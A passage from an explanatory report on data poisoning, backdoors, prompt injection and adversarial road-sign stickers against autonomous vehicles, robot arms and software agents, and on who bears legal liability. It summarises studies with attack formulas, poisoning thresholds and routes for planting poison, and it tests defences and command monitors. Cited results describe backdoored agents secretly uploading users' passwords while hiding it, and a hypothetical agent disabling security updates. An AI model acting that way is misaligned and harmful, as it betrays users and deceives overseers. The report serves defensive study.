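# Data poisoning and input manipulation of autonomous systems, and who is liable for the harm

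## How autonomous systems act on data, and where the data can be corrupted

An autonomous system is a machine or program that turns data into actions without a human deciding each one. Examples include driverless vans, drones that fly a route by satellite navigation, weapons that pick out a target with an onboard camera, and software agents that read a company's email and pay its invoices. Because everything these systems do depends on data, someone who corrupts the data can partly control their behaviour without taking over the controls.

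Data can be corrupted in two broad ways. Data poisoning changes the examples a system learns from, and input manipulation changes the data it receives once in use. Neither is new. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of these techniques from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first poisoning attack to 2006, against software that produced signatures for detecting computer worms. But people now let such systems do more. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes software agents already at work in critical infrastructure and defence, and advises organisations to give them only low-risk tasks.

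### From sensing to action

A driverless delivery van repeats a sense-decide-act loop many times a second. Cameras, radar, laser rangefinders and a satellite-navigation receiver take measurements. Software uses them to estimate the van's position on the map and what is around it, such as a cyclist on the right or a stop sign ahead. A planning program chooses a manoeuvre based on this estimate, the brakes or motors carry it out, and the sensors measure again.

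Engineers distinguish the state, which is the actual situation at a given moment, from the observation, which is the evidence of it that reaches the system. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of the safety and security of software agents, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) write the state as *s*, the observation as *o* and the action as *a*. Outside the laboratory, the system usually cannot read *s* directly, so it must choose *a* from *o* and its record of earlier observations. If somebody makes *o* misleading about *s* in the right way, the van will drive into the junction even if every later step works as designed.

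Software agents run the same loop with different components. The main one is a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The agent also has tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and a store of notes that serves as memory. Qi and colleagues divide the agent's loop into five stages: perceive, plan, act, reflect and learn. When reflecting and learning, an agent may write its conclusions back into memory, so a false statement in an email can still affect a payment days later.

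Modern autonomous systems usually make decisions with a learned model, whose rule comes from training rather than from code that a person wrote and others can read. The developer, meaning whoever builds or trains the system and puts it on the market or into service, supplies a large set of examples *D*, such as labelled pictures of road signs. An algorithm then adjusts the model's many internal numbers, the parameters *θ*, until its answers come close to the labels. The trained model takes a new input *x* and returns an answer *f*(*x*, *θ*). Apart from deliberate randomness in some models, the answer depends only on *x* and *θ*. A manipulator who leaves the program code alone can therefore alter the answer by changing *D*, changing *θ* directly, or changing *x*.

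*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), an early collaboration between lawyers and computer scientists on this problem, illustrates how completely a model depends on its examples. A model trained and tested only on blue flowers may score very well while having learned that blue things are flowers. The paper also points out that anyone with access can look at the model's parameters, which are tables of numbers, but nobody can readily explain what the tables compute. This makes it harder to assign blame after a crash, because there is no line of code that an engineer could identify as having turned a stop sign into a speed limit.

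### The points of entry

Training data is the earliest point at which someone can corrupt an autonomous system. Developers rarely make all of it themselves. Calo and colleagues describe the usual shortcuts: download whatever an image search returns for a category, ask volunteers online to label pictures, or infer labels from what people do, as when a phone keyboard learns from the next word its owner types. Each shortcut lets strangers contribute data. In one of their hypothetical cases, a lender invites internet users to rate pictures of behaviour from risky to risk-averse. Some teenagers supply thousands of pictures of skateboarders, all rated risk-averse, and one of them, whose own page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and defaults. A manipulator can also leave the pictures alone and change only their labels.

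It is hard to judge how often attackers actually poison data. In guidance on the AI supply chain, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and partner agencies in seven other countries say that hostile actors already poison training data, but they name no victim. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) calls poisoning a practical method in general but describes attacks on the training stages of language models now in use as largely theoretical.

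Many developers adapt a model that they downloaded from a sharing platform or paid a cloud company to train. Anyone who controlled that training, or altered the parameters afterwards, could have added a backdoor, a poisoned behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in the input. Hershkovitz notes that downstream developers inherit backdoors without knowing it, and that routine accuracy tests do not detect a well-made one.

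Once the van is on the road, it can be manipulated through its sensors. A manipulator can alter the thing a sensor measures, for instance by putting stickers on a sign, or can use sensor spoofing, which means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. Such manipulation happens largely in public space, where the developer does not own the road signs and no one guards them. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* conceded that most such work was still academic proof of concept, and that a car might detect an altered stop sign correctly with its laser sensor, though three of its authors had shown that an image classifier can mistake such a sign for a speed limit sign. Seven years later, Vassilev and colleagues reported increasingly sophisticated demonstrations under real-world conditions.

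A software agent reads emails, web pages, shared documents, its own stored notes and the replies its tools send back, and almost any of that text may come from a stranger. A language model receives its user's instructions in the same form as the material it is working on, so it can mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, agents also select tools partly by their written descriptions and pick persuasively described ones more often, so the maker of a malicious tool may need little more than a persuasive description to get an agent to use it.

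A backdoor planted through training data does nothing until someone presents the trigger, so Vassilev and colleagues class it as requiring control of both the training data and a later input. Investigators therefore have to examine both, and a different person may be responsible for each.

### Break-ins, jamming and ordinary error

Corrupting data is different from breaking into a system. Hershkovitz writes that a poisoner does not need to hack the code or the network, only to manipulate what the model learns. The van that misreads an altered sign is still running its original software. Much of computer-crime law depends on this difference. Calo and colleagues argue that the main US hacking statute would almost certainly apply if the manipulator had caused the same crash by entering the car through a security flaw and rewriting its software. For the altered sign, they find good arguments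 on both sides. The two kinds of attack can overlap, since a person may break into a database to poison it, and a downloaded model file may contain ordinary malicious code alongside its parameters.

A jammer drowns the satellite signal in radio noise so that the receiver reports no position, whereas a spoofer sends a counterfeit signal so that it reports a wrong one. Designers can prepare for a lost signal by having the van slow down and stop, but a plausible false position gives no warning. Security specialists similarly distinguish a breach of availability, which stops a service from working, from a breach of integrity, which makes it work wrongly. This distinction does not quite match the one between missing and false data, since a manipulator can poison training data so heavily that the model becomes useless to everyone, which Vassilev and colleagues count as a breach of availability.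 Courts have not always kept jamming separate from hacking. In *United States v. Mitra*, which Calo and colleagues discuss, a radio signal jammed a police dispatch and emergency-call station, and the court accepted the signal as a "transmission" under the hacking statute.

Autonomous systems also make mistakes that nobody provoked. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists poor or biased training data among the supply-chain risks but marks it "not an intentional attack". An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a restart. It would be pursuing its goal, and nobody would have corrupted anything. Investigators may struggle to tell such mistakes from attacks, because the van's log can show the same entry whether the model misread a dirty sign or a doctored one.

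### The parties, and one altered sign

The manipulator is the person, group or state that corrupts the data. (Computer scientists usually write "attacker", but "attack" has a special meaning in the law of armed conflict.) The deployer is whoever puts the system to use, whether a company, an owner or an armed force. The user is the person the system is working for at the time. The victim is whoever suffers the harm.

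Suppose a courier company runs a fleet of driverless vans. The carmaker that built them bought the camera software from a smaller firm. One night someone puts a few printed stickers on a stop sign. The next morning a van on its way to a pharmacy classifies the sign as a speed limit sign, continues into the junction and breaks a cyclist's leg. The carmaker and the software firm are developers, the courier company is the deployer, and the pharmacist is the user.

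If the police find the manipulator, he can argue that he never touched the van, that human drivers stopped at that sign all morning, and that a vehicle fit for the road would have stopped too. The carmaker can blame a stranger's deliberate crime, or the software firm. The software firm can answer that it only sold a component, and that the carmaker chose to rely on one camera when a map or a second sensor might have caught the mistake. The courier company never saw the inside of the model, but the carmaker may ask why it kept its vans on that route after two of them had misread the same sign the week before. The pharmacist only ordered a delivery. Most of these arguments can be true at once, while the cyclist's hospital bill remains to be paid.

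In a more malicious version from Calo and colleagues, an engineer at a driverless-car company discovers how to deface a stop sign so that the car accelerates, and tells the founder. The founder takes his own fleet off the road, then defaces the signs near a competitor's plant. A person is injured when one of the competitor's cars misses a stop sign and collides with another vehicle. The manipulator here is also a developer, and he clearly knew what the signs would do, while the competitor is both a wronged party and the maker of the car that failed to stop. Roles also overlap in the skateboarding case, where the teenager with the loan is both manipulator and user, and the victim is the lender, who built the model and put it to use.

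### What the law has to decide

Criminal liability determines whether the state may punish someone. A prosecutor must prove, to a high standard, that a particular person did something the criminal law forbids, usually with a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. In the sign case, the focus is on the manipulator and whether he meant to cause a crash, was testing a theory, or was just vandalising a sign. Companies and managers can also commit crimes, for example by knowingly sending out a dangerous vehicle. A conviction does not by itself compensate the cyclist, though some courts can add a compensation order.

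Civil liability determines who must compensate the victim. The standard of proof is generally lower, intent often does not matter, and several parties may have to share the cost. A developer can be liable for a defective product, or a deployer for carelessness, even where a third person's crime triggered the accident. Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues (2019), in *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, concluded that makers of vehicles, parts and software may face civil liability for criminal hacks, with product liability among the most relevant bodies of law. The study covered hacking, so applying its conclusion to a van that nobody broke into requires a further argument. The US hacking statute will not help the cyclist sue the carmaker. It allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions, as Calo and colleagues explain, but it imposes no liability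 for designing or making a vulnerable product.

The law of state responsibility is used to decide whether one country has wronged another. The question arises when an intelligence service corrupts the data, or when an army's drone strikes the wrong side of a border because someone falsified its navigation signal. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, set out the standard test in 2001: the conduct must be attributable to the state and must breach an obligation the state owes. A responsible state has to stop the wrongful conduct and make reparation, but no one is imprisoned under this law. Injured individuals usually depend on their own governments to press their claims.

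"Attribution" has two meanings. Technical attribution means finding out who corrupted the data, using evidence such as server logs, the history of a dataset, or footage from a street camera that filmed the person with the stickers. Hershkovitz lists it among the open research gaps. Agents make it even harder, because a manipulator who misuses an agent acts under the agent's trusted identity, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the resulting audit logs look legitimate. Legal attribution means deciding who the law treats as having committed the harmful act.

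Either question can be answered while the other stays open. If the footage clearly shows an employee of a rival courier firm putting up the stickers, a court still has to decide whether she acted for her employer or for herself. If she were a freelance hacker with ties to a ministry, the doubt would be whether she acted for the state. Conversely, when a navy's missile goes astray because of false position data, the launch is on its face an act of that navy's state, even if no one ever learns who sent the signal.

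## Poisoning a system before it is put to use

The courier company's van had a model trained on clean data, and someone manipulated its input on the street. A manipulator with access to the training data can instead alter it months before anyone buys the van, so that the camera software learns to classify a stop sign with a particular mark as a speed limit sign.

### Choosing data that trains the wrong model

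Suppose the developer's training set *D* holds *n* clean examples, each a pair (*x*, *y*) of an input and its correct label, and the manipulator slips in a set *P* of *m* examples of his own. A loss function *ℓ* measures how far the answer *f*(*x*, *θ*) of a model with parameters *θ* is from the label *y*. The developer cannot tell the two sets apart, so the training program adds up the loss over both and keeps the parameters with the smallest total:

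*θ̂*(*P*) = arg min over *θ* of Σ *ℓ*(*f*(*x*, *θ*), *y*), for all (*x*, *y*) in *D* and *P*

"Arg min" means the value that gives the smallest result. The manipulator's problem wraps around the developer's. He has a score *A*(*θ*), which gets smaller the more a model with parameters *θ* behaves as he wants, and he picks

*P̂* = arg min over *P* of *A*(*θ̂*(*P*)), with no more than *m* examples in *P*

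Mathematicians call this a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation. The manipulator chooses *P*, and the developer's training then sets *θ*. To solve the problem exactly, he would have to repeat the whole training for every *P* he considered, and he seldom knows *D*. In most of the experiments below, researchers made *P* by a fairly simple method and measured how well it worked. They often state the size of *P* as the poisoning rate, *q* = *m*/(*n* + *m*).

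The kind of poisoning depends on the score *A*. If *A* rewards mistakes of every sort, the system gets worse in general. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes early attacks that trained spam filters to block legitimate mail. If *A* rewards only mistakes on one kind of input, the poisoning is targeted. *BadNets* cites an experiment in which many users trained a model together, and an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data made it misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. Any developer who tested the model on that class would notice the errors.

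A backdoor avoids this by adding a condition. Write *T*(*x*) for the input *x* with the trigger added, *t* for the wrong answer the manipulator wants, and *λ* for the weight he puts on staying unnoticed. Summing over a set of ordinary examples, his score is

*A*(*θ*) = Σ [ *ℓ*(*f*(*T*(*x*), *θ*), *t*) + *λ* *ℓ*(*f*(*x*, *θ*), *y*) ]

The first term is small when the trigger produces the wrong answer, and the second when the model answers correctly without it.

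The crudest poisoned examples have false labels, such as a picture of a stop sign labelled "speed limit", and anyone who looks at the picture can spot the error. Poisoned examples with correct labels are harder to find. A manipulator might add a yellow square to some pictures of speed limit signs and keep their true label, hoping that the model will learn to associate the square with speed limits and then mistake a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed limit sign. This method usually takes more examples than false labelling, because the model can already recognise speed limit signs by their numbers and gains little accuracy by relying on the square.

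Some training data has no human-written labels. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes an attack on a driving model that predicts the next frames of a video. Each poisoned clip shows four frames of an approaching rider with a trigger tied to the rider, then four frames of genuine footage without the rider. The model learns from these clips to predict that the rider will vanish. A reviewer who checked only the later frames would find nothing false, because a camera recorded them.

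### The stop sign in BadNets

Gu and colleagues studied how an outside firm that a developer pays to train a model could tamper with it. Before tampering, their software correctly identified 99.5% of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, lit one pixel in the corner of each copy, added the copies to the training data under a wrong label, and retrained the software. They repeated this for all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The error rate on unaltered digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, but when the pixel was lit, the software gave the chosen wrong digit more than 99.9% of the time.

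They then poisoned a detector of American road signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images, so that it would misread a stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. The detector misread 90.3% of stop signs with the square. Versions that used a picture of a bomb or a flower instead misread 94.2% and 93.7%, respectively. On unmarked signs, the yellow-square detector's average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned detector. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

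An accuracy test runs the finished model on examples that the developer kept out of training and counts the right answers. None of the developer's stop signs has a yellow square on it, so the test measures only the second term of the backdoor score, which the manipulator has also made small. More test pictures of the same kind would not help, but breaking the results down by class sometimes might. The detector backdoored with a bomb sticker read only 76.3% of ordinary speed limit signs correctly, against 88.3% for the clean detector, although its average accuracy was only three points lower. Even then, the developer would see a mediocre detector but no evidence that a bomb sticker was involved.

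In the digit experiment, the attack worked when poisoned images made up a tenth of the training set. A firm that runs the training can easily add that many, but a stranger who can only post material on the web usually cannot. For years this seemed to protect models trained on enormous datasets.

### How few documents are enough

Training a large language model begins with pretraining, a long stage that uses text mostly from the web. Earlier experiments assumed that a manipulator controlled a fixed percentage of that text, for instance 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters. The study came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

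The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, then gave a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The researchers wanted the trained model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase. They measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and treated a rise of 50 as visible damage. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

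An average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. Dividing by the size of each training set gives the share:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

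If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the smallest model's share. At the older assumption of 0.1%, it would have needed some 155,000. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the backdoor worked.

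*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a partial explanation, using a single artificial neuron whose behaviour can be worked out exactly. If the neuron cannot learn new features, the trigger strength needed grows in proportion to 1/√*q* as the poisoning rate *q* falls. If it can, training builds a trigger detector into it, and the strength needed grows only with the fourth root of 1/*q*. If the poison is diluted twentyfold, the trigger must be about 4.5 times as strong in the first case but only 2.1 times in the second. Dilution is therefore a weak defence, though on this account the number of poisoned documents needed is not strictly constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison changes during pretraining as well as with model size.

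The 250-document result covers a very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor they planted, which switched the model from English to German. Their largest model is also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the experiment makes poisoning of data pipelines more plausible, but that it does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

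The manipulator also has to get his documents into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often he could do this by posting comments on other people's web pages. They sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they planted their text in stored copies. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that carried them then passed the kind of filters developers use. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, so a manipulator would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. An automated commenting program could do that, although the estimate assumes that every comment section accepts the post. Gibberish would be a poor choice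 of poison against developers who have a language model rewrite web text before training, because rewriting removed it, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behavior, issuing a command that downloads and runs a program from the manipulator's server. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The most effective poison was a set of ordinary-looking technical documents stating as fact that folder names of a certain kind call for this command. When a request contained such a name, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of requests, and the smallest for 13.1%. The models almost never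 issued it when the request contained no such name.

However, that dose was about half a million documents. Another trigger reached 20% in the same model at the full dose, but 1.4% in a single training run with 2,500 documents. Making a model run malicious code on cue seems to take far more poison than making it produce gibberish.

Follow-up studies reached different results on the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one company over its rival, then fine-tuned them on clean data. Afterwards, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. The two studies measured different behaviours in different ways, and neither used models large enough to show which trend would hold at commercial size.

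### Driving models and robot arms

Poisoning also works on models that steer machines. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used graffiti and a change of language as triggers in a model that interprets road scenes and written commands. With 2.5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average, and the backdoor never activated without its trigger.

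Robot arms increasingly run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of the images, the instruction and the correct movements. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes an attack that poisons a small fraction of the demonstrations by adding a visual and a verbal trigger and replacing the recorded movements with a long sequence that the attacker has chosen.

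In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a similar result by poisoning 1% of the demonstrations. On one set of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated test for robot control, the arm carried out the attacker's movements in 86.4% of attempts with the trigger and completed its normal task in 95.2% of attempts without it. The researchers first optimised the texture, size and position of a three-dimensional trigger object, then trained the clean and poisoned behaviour separately and merged the two into one model. Someone who only contributes demonstrations could not control training in this way, so the 1% rate applies to an attack by a dishonest trainer or model supplier.

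These experiments also define success differently. *State Backdoor* (2026) moved from simulation to a low-cost physical arm, with five everyday tasks such as opening a drawer, five models and a poisoning rate of 10%. It counted an attack as successful if the arm failed at its task. Making a robot drop a block takes much less control than making it carry the block somewhere else. Poisoning rates also vary widely. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), which gives the manipulator a second signal to suppress the backdoor, poisoned 20% of its data by default and compared its results with those of methods that used 2%.

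### Agents that learn from poisoned task records

Developers train software agents on task records, step-by-step logs of what an agent saw and did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned such records so that a harmless-looking piece of text would make the agent send the user's private information to an outside server. They first added poisoned records to about 4,000 clean ones for an agent that uses tools to serve retail customers. Forty poisoned records had no effect, 80 produced the leak in 1% of tasks, and 100 produced it in 97%. For a web-browsing agent with 45,000 clean records, the leak first appeared with 225 poisoned records and reached 99.1% of tasks with 454.

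Boisvert and colleagues also tested an attack that needs no access to the dataset. Many developers let a strong "teacher" agent explore websites and tools, record what it does, and train a cheaper agent on the logs. The researchers hid instructions in a web page and in a tool's replies, and the logs recorded the teacher following them. Before training, the cheaper model already followed the same hidden instructions in 17% of retail tasks and 41% of web tasks. After training on the logs, it did so in 100% and 92%. The poisoned retail agent also completed 44% of its tasks, up from 23% before training, so a developer who measured only task success would have seen only an improvement.

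*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) examines a publisher who poisons a model and then offers it for download. Once the computer's date reached a chosen year, an agent running the model still did what the user asked but also uploaded the user's passwords or keys. It did so in at least 99.6% of requests, and in the standard tests its replies never mentioned the upload. The model learned to leave this out without being specifically trained to conceal it, because the researchers had inserted the upload into ordinary conversations and left the original replies unchanged.

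They also did 161 training runs with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the set, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. Again the count mattered more than the share, but the threshold was several times higher than in Boisvert and colleagues' retail experiment, so developers can't treat any single number of examples as safe. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, which makes them easy to catch.

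### Defences, and how well they work

Hershkovitz finds that no single layer of defence reliably prevents poisoning, and urges government agencies to require provenance controls from the moment someone creates a dataset or model. A provenance record lists where each item came from and who handled it, ideally with a digital fingerprint that exposes later changes. Developers can use the record to detect a swapped file, and investigators can use it to look for the data that caused an accident. However, it does not show whether an item was already poisoned at its source. The record would be accurate for a poisoned comment collected from a newspaper's website, or for a deceived teacher agent's logs collected from the developer's own computers.

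Filtering means removing data that looks suspicious. Boisvert and colleagues tested four commercial and open safety filters on their directly poisoned records. The best filter flagged 7.5% of the poisoned web records, but also 9.3% of the harmless ones. On the logs from the deceived web teacher, one filter caught 69% of the poisoned records with no false alarms. It still missed more than 370, and 225 had been enough to introduce a backdoor.

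Another kind of filter flags examples with unusually low loss during training as suspicious, because models usually learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that no fixed cut-off separates the two precisely, because some clean examples are just as easy to learn. It proposes deliberately training a heavily backdoored model and using it to identify the poisoned examples.

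Checking training examples one at a time, or even testing a suspicious batch by itself, could miss a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to plant a backdoor alone but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. In the poisoned examples alone, nothing separates the trigger from the other features that accompany the bad behaviour. The clean examples share those other features without the bad behaviour, so the model learns to link the behaviour to the trigger.

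Trigger search looks for inputs that set off the bad behaviour in the finished model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) gives some reason to think this can work. Its triggers required up to ten particular strings to appear together. A defender with examples correctly labelled as triggering or not could learn the rule from about as many examples as the manipulator had needed to plant it. In practice, the defender rarely has those labels, because getting them means already knowing what sets off the model.

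Pallakonda and colleagues tried a cruder search that doesn't require guessing the trigger. They increased the randomness of the model's answers until the hidden behaviour appeared on its own. At one setting, a poisoned model made the malicious upload in about 1.3% of ordinary requests, but another round of training by the manipulator roughly halved that rate. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector that examines how fine-tuning has changed a model's parameters. It flagged every poisoned task, but also 97% of the harmless tasks in an airline customer-service test and all the harmless web tasks, which made it unusable.

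Retraining on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor, because clean data contains no triggers and so the loss doesn't penalise the triggered behaviour. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their American detector on clean Swedish signs, it read 74.9% of unmarked signs correctly but only 61.6% of marked ones. The original trainer could lower the second figure to 45.1% by first amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger, though this also reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat. Boisvert and colleagues trained backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, and the attack success rates stayed above 90%. Rewarding the retail agent for completed tasks made it more useful but left the backdoor's success rate at 99.6%. Clean training did weaken the English-to-German backdoor, so retraining sometimes helps, but a developer cannot rely on it.

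Certified bounds guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change a system's output, so the examples need not be detected. One method divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and uses the output with the most votes. Suppose 1,000 models classify a sign, with 640 voting for "stop" and 300 for "speed limit". Each poisoned example falls in only one part, so it can change at most one vote and narrow the gap of 340 by at most two. Up to 169 poisoned examples therefore cannot overturn the result, whatever they contain. The method reduces accuracy, because each model is trained on only a thousandth of the data. The loss would be too great for a large language model, which needs most of the available text to perform well. The guarantee also fails if the manipulator runs the training.

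A deployer who cannot inspect a system's training can still check what the system is about to do. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before an agent runs it. A fast program screens every command, and a language model assesses the doubtful ones. In a test, the monitor stopped every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, adding about half a second per command on average. However, the malicious commands were all copies of the same one, so the test did not show how well the monitor would handle unfamiliar ones.

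## Deceiving cameras, ranging sensors and satellite navigation

An attacker who never had access to a model's training data can still change the input *x* after the parameters *θ* are fixed. The attacker can deceive a camera by altering something in its view, or a laser rangefinder or satellite-navigation receiver by transmitting a false signal.

### How a small change moves the output

An adversarial input is an input designed to make a trained model give a wrong output. In the usual formal version, the manipulator starts with an ordinary input *x* whose correct label is *y*, and adds a change *δ* that may not exceed a limit *ε* in any element:

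choose *δ* to make *ℓ*(*f*(*x* + *δ*, *θ*), *y*) as large as possible, with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*

The manipulator adjusts the input *x* to raise the loss *ℓ*, which training had lowered by adjusting the parameters *θ*. To get a particular wrong answer *t*, he instead adjusts *x* to minimize the loss for *t*.

Take a picture of only four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts a constant. A score above zero means "stop" and one below zero means "speed limit". With weights (2, −1, 3, −2), a constant of 0.4 and the picture (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7), the score is

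2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.4

so the classifier correctly answers "stop". Now let *ε* be 0.1. The manipulator darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. The picture becomes (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8) and the score falls to −0.4, which means "speed limit".

The score fell by *ε* times the sum of the weights' sizes, or 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Any *ε* above 0.05 would have flipped the answer. In a picture of 10,000 pixels, with weights of size 0.01 and the same starting score, the sizes add up to 100, so a change of just over 0.004 per pixel flips the answer. That is about one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image, which is too small for anyone to see.

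A neural network behaves almost linearly over very small changes to its input. Software can calculate how each pixel affects the loss, shift all the pixels slightly accordingly, and repeat. This requires the model's parameters, *θ*. A manipulator who doesn't have them can design the change on a publicly available model and hope it also works on the target, which researchers call a transfer attack.

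### What a printed pattern has to survive

An attacker on the pavement, who cannot edit the camera's files, can still alter its images by putting a sticker on a sign. The sticker changes only a few pixels, but it can change them by any amount.

An autonomous van's camera takes many pictures of a sign as the van approaches. The sign is a few pixels wide in the first pictures, but in the last it is much larger and seen from the side. Sunlight, shade and the printer's inks also change its colours. People designing an attack therefore look for one pattern that makes the system misread the sign in as many different pictures as possible.

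*Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, by Kwik (2024), a specialist in the law of armed conflict, describes the best-known early success. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern that made Google's image classifier label it a rifle with around 90% certainty, even when they rotated it. Others made stickers and posters for road signs that either hid a stop sign from detection software or made the software detect a sign that was not there.

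Most of this work used models that academics had trained themselves. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), lists six earlier papers that hid or faked road signs in the physical world. Only two of them included tests on commercial cars, and each covered just one car model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which altered speed limit signs instead of hiding them, reported consistently deceiving one commercial system.

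### Tests on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues, who presented their work in February 2025, borrowed or rented four recent cars from popular brands. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, which made five functions to test. The researchers reproduced three published methods of hiding signs and designed each pattern on two public models, which gave 30 combinations. They drove each car past each altered sign three times, on the roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun.

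In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, which involved the same car, it never recognised the stop sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between models. The original rates also poorly predicted which method would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had deceived a commercial car with it. One of the two successes came from a method with a reported rate of 18.9%.

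The researchers found a likely reason in how cars store signs. They showed a parked car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Those cars had stored the sign's type and location, and cleared the record only after passing that location.

When a car stores the signs it detects, hiding a real sign becomes harder and faking one becomes easier. Suppose the approach to the sign consists of *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attacker's pattern succeeds in any one stretch with probability *p*. To hide a real sign, the pattern must succeed in every stretch, which has probability *pᵐ*. A fake sign needs to succeed only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵐ*. If *p* is 0.5 and *m* is 5, hiding works 3% of the time and faking 97%. Wang and colleagues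 applied the same reasoning to outdoor measurements of one published method, transferred to other public models, and calculated success rates of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one. The formula treats the stretches as independent, but a pattern that works in one stretch will probably also work in the next, so hiding may be easier than the formula suggests.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every pattern, and the car that two patterns deceived had memory. The low test speed of 5 mph also made the patterns less likely to succeed. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres from the starting point at 5 mph, but about four at 30 mph. If a pattern worked in 90% of one-second stretches, then by the formula it would have a 10% chance of hiding the sign at 5 mph and a 66% chance at 30 mph.

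The study shows that a manipulator cannot expect a pattern printed from an old paper to work on any given car. Commercial cars may still be vulnerable to someone who buys the same model and adjusts the pattern until it works. The researchers did not test fake signs on the cars, or signs altered to look like other signs, such as the stop sign that the courier van's software read as a speed limit. They note that the result in that case would depend on whether a later reading replaces the stored one.

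### Signs that give orders

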